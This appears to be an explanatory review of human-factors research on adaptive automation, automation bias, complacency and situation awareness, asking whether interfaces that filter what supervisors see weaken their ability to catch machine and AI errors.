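# Adaptive Automation and the Human Reviewer: Do Interfaces That Change What Supervisors See Weaken Their Ability to Catch AI Errors?

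## What do adaptive automation, misuse and situation awareness mean?

Adaptive automation changes, while it runs, how it divides work with a person or what it shows that person. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether such changes keep people alert or encourage them to stop checking. The argument now also applies outside cockpits and control rooms, because tools for overseeing AI systems make similar changes to which cases a person reviews, which evidence appears on the screen and which actions wait for approval. The person who has to notice the machine's errors is an "operator" in the classic experiments and a "reviewer" when the work comes from an AI system; "supervisor" covers both.

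A soldier might watch several drones from one screen. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation of this sort of job. An uninhabited aircraft flies over terrain, and possible targets appear in its video window as white squares. The operator zooms in on each one and identifies it from a list. Meanwhile, a ground vehicle follows a planned route, stops at obstacles and waits for the operator to send it on or find a way round. Radio messages keep arriving, and icons on a map of the area change. In a system with more vehicles, software might choose which video feed to enlarge, which icon to turn red and which reports to leave unopened in a log. The soldier would still answer for the mission, but what the soldier could notice would depend on a selection rule, which is the rule or learned policy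 that determines what an interface shows a supervisor and what it hides.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. In Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 model, a person controls a physical process through a computer. After the Second World War, designers had usually divided tasks between people and machines permanently, as Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues recounted in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013). During the 1980s, several researchers proposed that the division should change as demands changed, and a US Navy programme on cockpit automation then funded experiments on the idea.

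Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, distinguish the agent that performs a task from the agent that is responsible for its outcome. When a machine performs the task and a person remains responsible, the person takes on new work, such as monitoring and coordinating. The drone operator may no longer search for targets, but has to judge whether the software is finding them.

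### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for what people do with automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame the operator too quickly.

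In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undercut the controllers' potential benefits.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they can far outnumber correct alarms when threats are rare. Suppose that one drone image in a thousand contains a real threat, and that an alarm sounds for 95% of threats and 5% of harmless images. In 100,000 images, the alarm would sound for 95 of the 100 threats and for 4,995 harmless images, so fewer than two alarms in a hundred would be real. An operator would have a reason to mute this alarm, even though it catches 95% of threats. Parasuraman and Riley trace the problem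 to designers who balance false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the event is.

Misuse is harder to diagnose, because heavy reliance is not in itself a mistake. Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. An operator who spot-checks one classification in fifty may be well calibrated if the classifier is excellent but far too trusting if it is mediocre, so the operator's behavior alone is not enough to identify misuse. The same is true of two narrower terms, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking a machine less than its risk of failure warrants. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. On the drone screen, the absence of an alert may be the greater danger, because an operator can easily assume that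 no red icon means no threat.

### Situation awareness and how to test it

An operator can rely on the software sensibly and still lose track of the mission. Keeping track is usually called situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divided into three levels in 1995. At level 1, perception, the operator notices that the ground vehicle has stopped. At level 2, comprehension, the operator understands that an obstacle blocks the planned route and leaves the vehicle exposed. At level 3, projection, the operator anticipates that an enemy unit will reach the vehicle before it can get clear.

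Endsley also devised the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator quick questions about what was happening, then grades the answers against the simulation's data for that moment.

Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, applied the method to eight people in a simulated control room. Each person completed two trials with each of five versions of the simulator, one manual and four with different kinds of automated help. Each trial lasted about 50 minutes, including about 20 minutes of answering questions. The screens went blank three times per trial, and each time the participant moved to a second computer to answer nine questions, three for each level of awareness.

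The researchers also changed the standard SAGAT procedure. Earlier work in air traffic control had found SAGAT rather insensitive. One suspected reason was that controllers keep only the important aircraft in mind, which lowers their scores on a test that treats all aircraft alike. So at each freeze the experimenter picked the three aircraft with the highest priority, such as those on conflicting courses, sketched their positions on a blank radar screen and asked only about them.

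Even in the improved version, SAGAT tests what people can recall with the screen off, not how well they detect errors. Someone who remembers little but knows where to look may catch a fault that a high scorer misses. And if a display shows people five facts and hides a sixth, their scores may well go up if the test doesn't include a question about the sixth.

### The four stages of automation

Which functions a machine takes over matters as much as how fully it takes them over. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions designers can automate into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Automation at each stage can range from none to complete. Perry and colleagues built one version of their simulator for each stage.

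| Stage | What the machine does | Version in Perry and colleagues' simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gathers data | A rotating scan line shows each aircraft's route, speed and destination for two seconds as it passes |
| Information analysis | Combines data | A table lists every aircraft and names those in conflict |
| Decision selection | Recommends or chooses an action | The display recommends a change of course or speed, and which aircraft should receive it |
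| Action implementation | Carries the action out | An automated tower takes over all aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre |

Scores depended on which stage was automated. Participants scored higher on perception with the scan line than with any other version, including manual control. Comprehension was somewhat better during manual periods than during automated ones, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062), and eight participants are too few for a firm conclusion.

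The first two stages make up information automation, which gathers, filters, highlights or summarises information and leaves the decision to the person. The last two make up decision automation, which recommends or selects a course of action and may also carry it out. Real systems mix the two. The American missile-defence system THAAD, for example, automates the first three stages to a fairly high degree but leaves the execution of a specific action under human control.

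Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers that they could automate the early stages very heavily with little loss of performance, particularly with highly reliable algorithms, but should limit the automation of decisions where lives are at stake. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo repeat the advice. Part of their reasoning is that information automation does not hide the raw data from the operator. That is true of the scan line, which adds facts to a radar screen that still shows every aircraft, but not of the drone dashboard, which filters data. A filter counts as information automation because it leaves every decision to the person, but it removes part of the raw record, the unfiltered data from which software makes a display. The advice about early stages therefore does not automatically apply to interfaces that select what the operator sees.

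### Who makes the change, and what sets it off

Automation at any stage can stay fixed or vary during operation. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) calls the fixed kind "static", such as an autopilot that keeps one level of control until the pilot steps in. In adaptable automation, the person changes the division of tasks or the display, while in adaptive automation the system does so without waiting for an instruction. According to Johnson (2025), choosing between these two designs means deciding who can change the division of tasks and when.

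Both designs have drawbacks. An adaptable system requires operators to choose the level of automation, which adds a task when they may already be overloaded. An adaptive system makes that choice for them but can surprise them, and Billings and Woods warned in 1994 that its behaviour may be unpredictable to the user. As compromises, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest that the software could ask permission before a change, or announce a change and make it unless the operator overrides it.

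There is less experience with working adaptive automation than the amount of writing about it suggests. Vogl and colleagues screened a decade of aviation research down to 133 articles, and only 13 applied adaptive automation in practice. Most of the others were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, and the classic list has four, which designers can combine. The simplest is a critical event. For example, an aircraft switches on all its defences when a sudden weapon-delivery sequence begins. But designers have to foresee the event, and the trigger fires regardless of how the operator is coping. A second method uses a model of the operator to predict when in a mission people are likely to do badly. The system then provides help at that point, for strong and weak performers alike.

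Adapting to measured performance tailors the automation more closely to the individual operator. In one condition of the drone simulation, software took over target identification only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Perry and colleagues used a side task in which participants watched a gauge and corrected its pointer when it strayed. Poor scores on this task switched on automated help with the air traffic. Such measures lag by tens of seconds to many minutes.

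Physiological signals respond faster. In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues let participants' brain signals switch a tracking task between automatic and manual modes, and compared this with a design in which users had control. Systems can also use heart and eye signals. Hancock and colleagues explain that systems typically convert several signals into an estimate of the person's state, using a classifier trained on data from the same operator or from similar people.

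All four methods track the surroundings or the operator, and none tracks whether the automation is wrong unless designers define a fault as a critical event. If the target classifier starts to fail on a quiet day with a relaxed and attentive operator, none of them would prompt the dashboard to show more.

Feigh and colleagues distinguish four kinds of change an adaptive system can make: who does a task, when it happens, how the system and the user exchange information, and what content appears. One system can make several of these changes at once. Their example is a message scheduler for soldiers. When it detects high workload, it takes over sorting the messages, changes their order and stops pushing them to the soldier, who has to fetch them instead.

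For catching errors, the important distinction is between changes in who does the work and changes in what the person sees. An operator who knows that the software has taken over target identification can decide to check it, but a report that never reaches the screen gives no cue that there is anything to check. Feigh and colleagues describe a pilot whose engine has failed and whose adaptive display shows routine weather updates instead of nearby emergency landing sites. They call this a safety concern as well as an annoyance. The pilot may be unable to tell from the display that anything is missing.

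### Four things to measure

The question of whether a changing interface weakens people's ability to catch errors combines four separate questions, and an interface can do well on one but badly on another.

1. What share of all actual errors do the person and the machine catch together? This is the joint catch rate.
2. What share does the person catch of the errors that the interface shows?
3. How many errors, and how serious, lie in what the interface hides?
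4. How well does the person catch errors later, without the help?

A simple formula connects the second and third. If an interface shows a share *r* of the errors, and the person catches a share *h* of those shown, then the person catches *r* × *h* of all errors. Let *u* be the share that the same person would catch with no filter. Filtering improves human detection only if

*r* × *h* > *u*, or equivalently *h* > *u* / *r*.

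Suppose the interface shows 90% of errors, and a person catches 30% of errors without filtering. Out of 100 errors, 90 reach the screen, and the person must catch more than 30 of them for filtering to help, so *h* must exceed 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. If a shorter list leaves time for a closer look and *h* rises to 0.5, the person catches 45 errors. If the person looks no more closely than before and *h* stays at 0.3, the total falls to 27.

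If a filter hides one error in ten, a modest gain in attention is thus enough to offset the loss. If it hides half of them, *h* must be above 0.6. Once the interface shows 30% of errors or fewer, no gain in attention can offset the loss, because the person cannot catch errors that the screen doesn't show.

An experiment that measures only *h* leaves the question open, even if *h* is high. The two quantities may also change together, because a person who believes that the filter lets every error reach the screen has less reason to open the log. A reviewer who rejects everything has an *h* of 1, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

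The joint catch rate must be considered separately from the person's own because the software corrects some errors by itself. Suppose that of 100 errors, the software fixes 40, shows the person 50 and misses 10, and the person catches half of the 50. Together they catch 65, but the person catches only 25 of them, compared with the 30 they would have caught alone. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long the software keeps fixing those 40 errors and on which errors it misses.

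Perry and colleagues measured how well people performed without help, but only over a short time. They compared performance in the manual periods between spells of automation within a single half-hour simulation. Participants landed more aircraft safely in these periods when the automation had gathered or analysed information than when it had recommended decisions or taken over control. To find out how months of using a filter affect a person's skill, researchers would have to test people on the unfiltered task before they start using the filter and again after they stop.

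## Why do people miss the failures of automation that usually works?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens, and bad at taking over because skills fade without practice and machines tend to fail in unusual conditions, which call for more skill than routine ones. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

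Later experiments showed in more detail how monitoring fails. An operator might steer a simulated aircraft with a joystick while also watching four gauges for faults. When software begins to announce the faults, the operator at first checks the gauges after every alert, and often between alerts. Each check confirms that the software was right but takes the operator's eyes off the steering, so the operator checks less often. After an hour without a software failure, the operator no longer expects one, and may mistake an odd reading for a flicker even when looking straight at it. By then the operator knows only what the gauges showed at the last check. When the software does fail, the operator has to notice the failure and also work out what has happened since that check.

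A failure that nobody notices looks to the operator like correct operation, so a run of missed failures can raise trust in the software and make later failures easier to miss.

### Attention goes to the other tasks

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that automation can make people complacent. They compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people who had other work to do were substantially worse at detecting failures of the constant kind. When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently under both arrangements, so boredom alone cannot explain the result. Unlike an uneven record, a steady one gives operators a reason to stop looking. Some designers later tried to break up that steadiness by handing tasks back to the operator from time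 to time.

Drivers behave in a similar way. *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Highly Automated Driving* (2014) reviews research on cars that control their own speed and distance and cars that also steer. With either system, drivers who take up other tasks have less situation awareness than in manual driving. The main difference is that drivers with cruise control have less opportunity to take up other tasks, because they still have to attend to the road.

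People monitor automation even less well when its failures are rare. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) reports that Molloy and Parasuraman tested in 1996 whether people would notice a single failure, and also found that they monitored a highly reliable system poorly. It also describes a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand in three sessions of about 100 minutes each while an alarm system found and fixed faults on several displays. The alarm system was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses participants caught, and the longer they took to respond to them. Experience with the system did not help.

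How much an operator's inattention affects safety depends on how many faults the automation misses. Out of a thousand faults, a system with 87% reliability misses 130 and one with 99.7% reliability misses three. An attentive operator who catches 90% of the first system's misses still lets 13 faults through, while an operator who has stopped checking the second system lets through three. Experiments that measure only the operator's performance therefore cannot distinguish a dangerous arrangement from a good one.

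### Missed events and wrong instructions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow an aid's instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students in an experiment published in 1999. Each student kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 events. The aid missed six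 of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses, no aid | Correct responses, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Missed the event | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | about 6 | 2.08 |
| All events | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for students without it. They followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid got right and about six fewer on the others. At the same response rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid were wrong on about one event in five. That calculation counts all errors equally, whereas airlines would treat some as more serious than others.

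Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility, or that following it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Overconfidence in the aid does not obviously explain the errors, since the students who used it estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Skitka then tested safeguards on another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in a pair had to monitor the instruments. Some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, others that they must, and a third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

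Neither a second person nor the on-screen prompt made a difference to either kind of error. Students who had to verify made an average of 3.31 commission errors out of six, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 among those who could verify but didn't have to. Teaching people about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 but did not change omission errors. These results are discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on a second person or an on-screen reminder, including people who supervise AI agents. The training may have helped only with commission errors because an instruction from the system gives a person something specific to check, while an unannounced event gives no hint of when to look.

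### Taking over after a failure

After people notice that automation has failed, they still have to take over from it, and those who have been watching a machine are slow to do so. Endsley and Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 study, they automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends decisions from stored rules, and then had it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

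The effects of automation also depend on which part of the task the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 people performed a demanding control task with different divisions of labour. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only as long as it worked. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. This fits poorly with a simple rule that more automation means less awareness.

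In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated, counting a version as more automated if it automated a later stage or did more within the same stage. Then they correlated the ranks with the results, so 1 would mean that every step up improved the result and −1 that every step made it worse. Routine performance rose with automation (0.51), but situation awareness fell (−0.29), as did performance after the automation broke down completely (−0.34). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The harm seemed most likely when designers went from automating the analysis of information to automating the selection of actions.

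The finding on recovery is less certain than the one on routine work. It rests on nine of the 18 experiments, and its p-value of 0.031 comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would double the p-value to 0.062, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Recovery is also a different skill from catching errors. In these trials the automation failed completely and people had to do its job by hand. Someone might do that well and still overlook a plausible wrong answer from a system that otherwise seems to be working.

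Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the trade-off holds in complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and that in one of those four, military personnel worked on tasks outside their expertise. In their own experiment, which they were then preparing for publication, licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scope control-room simulator, with four levels of automation for their procedures. More automation made no difference to routine performance or workload, and it had a large positive effect on situation awareness (a partial eta-squared of 0.30).

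The nuclear result doesn't fit the lumberjack effect, because awareness moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted. But it provides little evidence about recovery, because Jamieson and Skraaning give no figure for performance after a breakdown. Of the five experiments with non-students that they compare, only one, with air traffic controllers, has such a figure. That figure is zero, meaning that the degree of automation had no detectable effect, but one null result is weak evidence either way. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may predict what happens in simple tasks that students learn in a few hours.

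Jamieson and Skraaning argue more broadly that "levels of automation" is a faulty concept that more data won't repair. They cite a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had tried to define rigid levels and then abandoned them. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single scale from low to high automation. Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to an essay by David Kaber, who had criticised the evidence for such models but wanted to refine them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, answered the same essay by defending the trade-off model, arguing that a mixture of simplifying and elaborating it could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. The disagreement is partly about what a model is for, but researchers could settle much of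 it by putting experienced operators in a realistic simulator, varying the automation and then making it fail.

### When checking less is the right choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in 2000. An operator with several displays cannot look at all of them at once, so even an operator using the best strategy will miss some failures. It is also sensible to look less often at something that rarely goes wrong. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal operator would look and show that real operators look less often.

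In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in the red zone for 10 seconds and then reset itself. If an operator glanced at the gauges every *t* seconds, where *t* is at least 10, they would see a fraction 10 / *t* of the faults that the aid did not announce. An operator who glanced every 20 seconds would miss half of these faults without any lapse of concentration.

Now let *m* be the number of unannounced faults per second, *v* the value of catching one, and *c* the cost of a glance in lost performance on other tasks. The net benefit per second is

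(10 × *m* × *v* − *c*) / *t*.

The operator should look every 10 seconds if the part in brackets is positive, and never if it is negative. In Skitka's experiment, students without an aid had 78 gauge events to find in about 67 minutes, or one every 51 seconds, so looking regularly made sense for them if a catch was worth more than about five glances. Students with the aid had only four unannounced gauge events to find in the same time, so a perfectly rational student who valued a catch at less than 100 glances might have stopped looking and missed all four.

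A glance interferes with other work more at some moments than at others, so a real operator would probably cut back gradually. Still, the model shows that a low detection rate proves little when nobody has fixed *v* and *c*. Neither the 1993 experiment on constant reliability nor the one by Bailey and Scerbo meets Moray and Inagaki's standard, since both measured monitoring by how well people performed. *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, an earlier report by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey on their own alarm experiment, cites the 1993 result both as a sign that people adapt well to changes in reliability and as a sign that they are insensitive to them.

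Skitka's experiment gives some reason to think that the students checked too little. If they had given up gauge checks to steer better, their steering should have improved. It did not improve significantly, so they seem to have gained little from the attention they saved.

The commission errors are harder to excuse. The aid gave about 94 instructions, of which six were wrong, so a check was worth making if the effort it took was less than about a sixteenth of the harm of following a wrong instruction. The operator also knew exactly when and where to look. In the follow-up experiment, the students who had to verify every instruction had no choice about how often to check, and they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. They failed by the standard they were given, though not necessarily by that of optimal sampling. We can't tell from Skitka's button presses whether they failed to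 look, or looked and believed the aid anyway.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey recorded where people looked. Their 65 engineering students steered, managed fuel and watched gauges for three blocks of 10 minutes, with 16 gauge faults in each block. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that caught 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% or 93.75% of the faults and never sounded falsely. Students with the two best alarms spent a small and steady share of their time looking at the gauges. Students with the worst alarm looked at them increasingly as the blocks went on, much as the group without an alarm did. Students therefore adjusted their attention in the direction a rational account predicts.

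As the alarms became more reliable, students caught a smaller share of the faults the alarms missed, falling from 75% to 51%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the 13 students with the best alarm each faced only three such faults, or 39 in all. The students with the best alarms did not report trusting them too much, and they rated the 93.75% reliable alarm at about 87%. Onnasch and colleagues tracked how often students looked but did not calculate how often an ideal student would have looked, so they provide only half of the comparison Moray and Inagaki asked for.

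People catch a smaller share of automation's failures when it is reliable, but experimenters have rarely shown that they are wrong to let this happen. That may not reassure an organisation that depends on the catches, because *v* in the model is the value to the operator. A student who takes part for course credit loses almost nothing by missing a fault, and a night-shift operator with a production target may feel the burden of every check more than the small chance of an accident. Both may sample far too little for everyone else's needs even when they sample optimally for their own.

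### Silence, alarms and disuse

So far the danger has mostly been that people trust a machine when it is silent. Joachim Meyer called this reliance and distinguished it from compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds. One can change without the other. If an alarm system misses events, people learn not to rely on its silence and go back to watching the raw data. False alarms instead reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all. The last step is disuse, in which the operator mutes the alarm and loses its correct warnings too.

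Designers usually accept false alarms in order to miss fewer events. Wickens and Colcombe tested this trade-off in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* with student pilots, who had to keep a cursor on target while watching a small traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. With the basic two-state alert, 80 aircraft appeared in each condition, 46 of them in conflict with the pilot's own, and the warning system was wrong about 20. In the first experiment, it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered its threshold, so it missed four conflicts and gave 16 false alarms.

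As expected, pilots complied less with the system that gave more false alarms. But they steered better and detected conflicts more accurately. Because this system missed fewer conflicts, pilots could trust its silence more and leave the traffic display alone until an alarm went off. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers are somewhat justified in tolerating false alarms.

The size of this effect depends on how common real conflicts are. More than half the aircraft in the experiment were on a conflicting course, so even the second system's alarms were correct 72% of the time. With one conflict per hundred aircraft, the same settings would produce about 51 false alarms for every real one. If false alarms become frequent enough, operators stop responding. Wickens and Colcombe mention air traffic control systems in which well over half of all alarms may be false.

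People can also reject good advice from a system that has never sounded an alarm. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, the students saw a computer's answer before giving their own. They made errors on 27% of the pictures the computer had got wrong and 13% of those it had got right, whether its accuracy was 60%, 75% or 90%. The researchers interpreted this as more misuse (relying on the computer when it was wrong) than disuse (rejecting its answer when it was right), though the pictures the computer got wrong may have been harder for people too.

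In other experiments, the students answered first and saw the computer's verdict afterwards. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the computer's on ten pictures drawn at random, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among students who had learned that the computer was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to the order of events, since advice that arrives first can take the place of a person's own search. The tasks also differed in that students in the first case judged each picture, while those in the second made a single choice about whose answers to bet on. The second case still shows a mistake more clearly than most experiments on complacency do, because the students knew the error counts and the payment, and most of them chose the worse bet.

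### How reliable does an aid have to be?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon combined 22 studies to find out when an imperfect aid is better than none. They scored the person and the aid together and found that joint performance rose linearly with the aid's reliability. Below about 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 65% to 75%), people did worse with the aid than without it.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey tested alarms on both sides of that line and found no sudden drop in performance there. Even the 68.75% alarm helped students catch more faults than students with no alarm. But they looked at the gauges just as much as the students without an alarm, and they lost their early lead in steering. Despite the decline in human detection, students who responded to every alert would, together with the best alarm, have caught about 97% of the faults, against 92% with the worst. Onnasch and colleagues also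 describe an earlier experiment with simulated drones, in which the alarm was 60% reliable and prone to misses. People who used it watched the supported task more closely than people without an alarm, yet performed worse at it.

The threshold is therefore better understood as a rough average over many laboratory tasks than as an exact cutoff. The break-even point in Skitka's data is nearer 80%, though that calculation is of uncertain value. People may also keep following an aid after it has become so unreliable that they would do better to ignore it.

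A single percentage also doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms, or account for how rare the events are. The drone alarm in the earlier example classified 95% of the images correctly, far above any estimate of the threshold, but almost all of its alarms were false.

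## Does shifting tasks between person and machine keep supervisors alert?

Several researchers proposed keeping operators alert by having machines hand tasks back from time to time, or help only when the operator was struggling. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, written for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) argued for this approach, expecting a flexible division of work to regulate workload, keep operators vigilant and preserve the manual skills needed after a failure. They admitted that design guidelines rested mostly on "armchair" analysis, because hardly anyone had tested whether pilots could use such systems well.

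### Ten minutes of manual work

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether a short period of manual work would make people better at monitoring automation afterwards. Participants operated a simplified flight simulator in three 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine. The software missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to spot those themselves.

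In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the software. The researchers called this model-based allocation, because it relied on a general prediction that monitoring would be poor by then. In a performance-based group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over the task. Control participants kept the automation throughout. All three groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes, but after the manual period both adaptive groups detected significantly more than the controls.

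Detection rates are available for an earlier run of the same design with 18 non-pilots, which Morrison (1993) included with other early results from the Navy's research in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Before the manual period, all three groups caught about 35% of the failures. In the first ten minutes after it, the adaptive groups caught about 60% and the controls roughly 30%, but the gap narrowed over the following blocks. In a related experiment, people who did the engine task entirely by hand caught about 75% of malfunctions, so the manual period temporarily restored much of the detection lost under automation.

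Experienced pilots showed the same pattern, with higher detection rates. Eight pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% under automation, and a period of manual control again improved their monitoring. The researchers also gave another group of non-pilots two manual periods, one in the second session and one in the third, and detection improved after each. They suggested that repeated manual periods could sustain monitoring performance indefinitely, but that is a large extrapolation from two periods.

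These are large effects in small groups, with six people in each if the researchers divided the 18 evenly. The experiment is also weak evidence on whether measuring the operator first is worthwhile. The standard in the performance-based group was a detection rate of 57%, and the average was near 35%, so most people must have failed it. The two adaptive groups therefore probably received almost the same treatment, which would explain why they did equally well.

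The design also can't separate the effect of manual work from the effect of interruption alone, because nothing changed for the control group. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) addressed this question in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, using a simulation with several drones. The level of automation changed with the operator's performance in one group and with the passage of time in another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. This is consistent with people benefiting from change itself, but the performance-based group had significantly more changes, so the groups differed in more than what triggered them. Ruff and colleagues recommended a yoked study, in which each person in one group receives the same schedule of changes that a partner in the other group triggered.

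There is also a cost that detection rates for the operator alone leave out. During the manual period, the software catches nothing. Let *R* be the share of malfunctions that the software catches, and *h* the share of the remainder that the operator catches. Their joint catch rate is

*R* + (1 − *R*) × *h*.

Suppose the software catches 90% of malfunctions and the operator catches 30% of those it misses. Together they catch 93%. A ten-minute manual period raises the operator's rate to 60% and the combined rate to 96%, but during that period the operator works alone and catches only about 75%. Detection is therefore 18 percentage points lower for those ten minutes and three points higher afterwards. The improvement would have to last an hour at full strength to make up for the loss, and in the experiment it began to fade sooner. If the software catches only 70%, detection is four points lower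 during the manual period and nine points higher in the next ten minutes. So hand-backs make most sense for mediocre automation, unless the software keeps running in the background during the manual period and alerts the operator to anything missed.

How often tasks switch between person and machine also matters. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, 24 non-pilots worked by hand for ten minutes, had one of three tasks automated for the next ten, and then took it back. Their performance on the other tasks improved while they had help, and they did not get worse when the help ended. But in a later experiment, steering switched to automatic for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in a 20-minute session, and people with more switches performed worse. The analysis was preliminary, and since operators chose the switches in half of the sessions, some may have asked for more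 help because they were already doing badly.

### Adding help instead of removing it

A system can also respond to poor performance by giving the operator more automation. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, tried this in a simulation of an uninhabited aircraft and a ground vehicle. Sixteen adults each completed twelve five-minute missions. In each mission, they had to identify 20 targets, deal with seven stops by the ground vehicle and monitor 20 radio call signs. Eight times per mission, an icon on the map jumped two grid squares, and participants had to press the space bar if they noticed.

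In the manual missions, participants did everything themselves. In the fixed missions, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. The table gives results for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated from 0 to 100 at the end.

| Measure | Manual | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
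|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of aid beat manual control on all three measures. The adaptive aid also beat the fixed aid on noticing map changes and on workload, but the difference in situation awareness was not significant. The share of changes noticed rose from 42.9% to 57.8%, a relative improvement of about 35%, although the article gives 54% in one place.

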